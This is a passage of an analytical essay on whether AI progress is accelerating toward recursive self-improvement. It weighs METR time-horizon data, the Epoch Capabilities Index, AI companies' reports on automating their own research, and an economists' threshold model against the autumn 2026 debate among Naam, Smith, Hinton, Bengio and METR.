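Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of intelligence that showed consistent exponential growth. One candidate now is the time horizon, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, the horizon at 50% success was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude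 Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

METR's January figures implied that AI models' time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the recent doubling time at about four months. Growth was therefore exponential, and faster after 2024. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. METR's measurements therefore can't show whether progress among the strongest models has since sped up or slowed down.

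The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, gives a different impression. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The rate has stayed close to that since, at about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The pace therefore increased once and then held roughly steady, whereas under hyperbolic growth it would have kept increasing.

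Even the steady rise required exponentially growing resources. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that each tenfold increase in effective training computation (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) adds about 15 points. This is Thorstad's pattern of linear gains from exponential inputs, though time horizons grew exponentially over the same period. The two measures are compatible, just as a chess rating is compatible with the odds of winning. But neither directly measures how much AI research the systems can do.

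### What AI companies report about automation

AI companies publish figures that come closer to this. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and the company's tests of judgement showed a smaller gain. When choosing the next step in a research project, Claude models from 2025 did better than Anthropic's own researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.

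In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. Even so, the company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because if the 26% had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the work as a whole would have gone only about 1.35 times faster.

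OpenAI's figures also show heavy use of AI. A company chart that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog shows that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steepest rise came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. This spending suggests that researchers find AI useful, but it doesn't show how much they discovered. Help Net Security reported in September that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

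The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, allows a more direct comparison with human work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed, though it called the figure very uncertain. It then gave six AI models the record-holding program from March 2026 and budgets of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because earlier contestants had already found the easy improvements, but an AI that repeatedly improved itself would face the same difficulty.

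In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. They note that the mathematician Terence Tao and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, among others, have said that such agents so far collect only low-hanging fruit. A robot that can reach only the low branches causes a sudden increase in the harvest, but no further increase until somebody builds a taller one. In AI research, the agent's easy findings may help people build a more capable agent, so they matter more than low fruit does in an orchard.

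### How strong the feedback is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, is an attempt to put a number on this feedback. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI makes its own progress speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training computation. It occurs if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the return to research, meaning how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster
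- the rise in research effort that more capable AI brings
- the rise in capability that better algorithms bring

This product does not depend on the scale used to measure capability. If a scale makes capability appear to rise faster, the effort gained per unit of capability falls by the same factor. The product therefore avoids the problem with points and doublings in Bostrom's model.

Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the research effort behind it both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, measured in points on the Epoch index. AI progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if the second number exceeded 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

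Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. The comparison is rough because it combines one model's score with a survey about another, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

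The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper lists several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the result changes a good deal depending on which estimate is used. The table keeps the other figures the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
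| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold would be only 9% per point. But research effort may be growing faster than the threefold rate used in the calculation, which would raise it again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The 9% is also an average over a period when the effect was probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues say that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. So the feedback could pass the threshold even though the average was below it.

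Passing the threshold would not guarantee a lasting explosion, because progress might come in growth spurts. By Amdahl's law, if AI can speed up only one of two equally long processes in training a model, training will become at most twice as fast. Some improvements also have natural limits. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest.

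AI progress might also accelerate only in a narrow range of work. Programs can quickly check whether a new training method lowers a model's error or whether a proof is valid, so AI can practise and improve at such tasks. It might become superhuman at them while improving more slowly in medicine or management, where good feedback takes longer. Such an acceleration would satisfy the economists' condition without immediately producing superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The economists add that a narrow system might discover how to learn from little data, which would broaden its abilities.

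Two of the paper's authors work at METR. In a July 2026 note on METR's website, they call the calculation "very loose" (METR, 2026). They do not think the evidence for any of the possible obstacles is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The dispute in autumn 2026

In September, Ramez Naam, who had earlier used the difficulty of chemistry to argue against a fast takeoff, argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that no explosion is imminent. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the post, summarises its main points in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. He also argues that, because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability speeds up research by less, and that faster progress requires exponentially more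 computing power and money. Finally, he saw no sign that the pace of AI progress was increasing.

The following day, Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* on a paper in which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with others, warn that society is not ready for a rapid intelligence explosion. Their warning is compatible with Naam's reading of the data, because people can have good reason to prepare for an event that has not begun, especially if it would leave little time to react.

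Some striking forecasts don't depend on an intelligence explosion. A paper by more than 20 researchers, which Exame covered that month, mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. If the time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach about 1,700 hours by June 2028, or ten months of full-time work. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the horizon would be about 230 hours, or six weeks. Even the faster trend assumes a constant doubling time. But both figures describe tasks that AI completes only half the time, so they fall well short of automating a research laboratory.

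In November, METR published a study of Anthropic based on extensive access to the company. Its main finding was that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks "at around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. Smith, who works at OpenAI, quotes this finding in the essay *Iron Makes Iron*, along with METR's guess that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

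This is the best evidence against Naam's claim that progress had not sped up, and it is more recent than Anthropic's own finding of no sustained doubling. But it has serious limits. Outsiders cannot check it, because Anthropic removed a lot of data from the public version and METR relied on the company's internal index of capability. *Iron Makes Iron* also mentions critics who attribute Anthropic's progress to spending on computing power that is growing even faster than capability. METR's statement about training computation does not fully answer them, because companies also use computing power for experiments and to run AI agents. The finding also covers well-specified tasks, where a narrow acceleration would appear first.

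A doubled pace may not sustain itself either. Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity once and then stops improving it. Algorithms would at first improve twice as fast, but researchers would also use up the easier ideas sooner, so in the growth model the pace would gradually fall back towards its old rate. An explosion requires the extra progress to keep increasing research effort by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. One doubling, measured over about a year, is not enough evidence to tell which case applies.

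Smith describes economists and commentators on both sides. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has sped up, but they find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. Using their own model, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, as Thorstad expected. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to major results in a few years by persistently pursuing many easy gains. He expects a similar jump in AI's ability to improve itself. The comparison is plausible for experiments that a computer can score quickly, but weaker for those that need a large, expensive training run.

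Several forecasters shortened their estimates after the METR study. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, they include the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects very rapid progress soon and has called for a pause. The post puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Because these revisions are largely reactions to METR's finding, they do not independently confirm it. According to the post, small changes in the rate of acceleration can also lead to very different dates. In the growth model, raising *l* from 1 to 1.3 cuts the time for twenty doublings from 20 years to about five, and present data are too imprecise to tell those two values apart.
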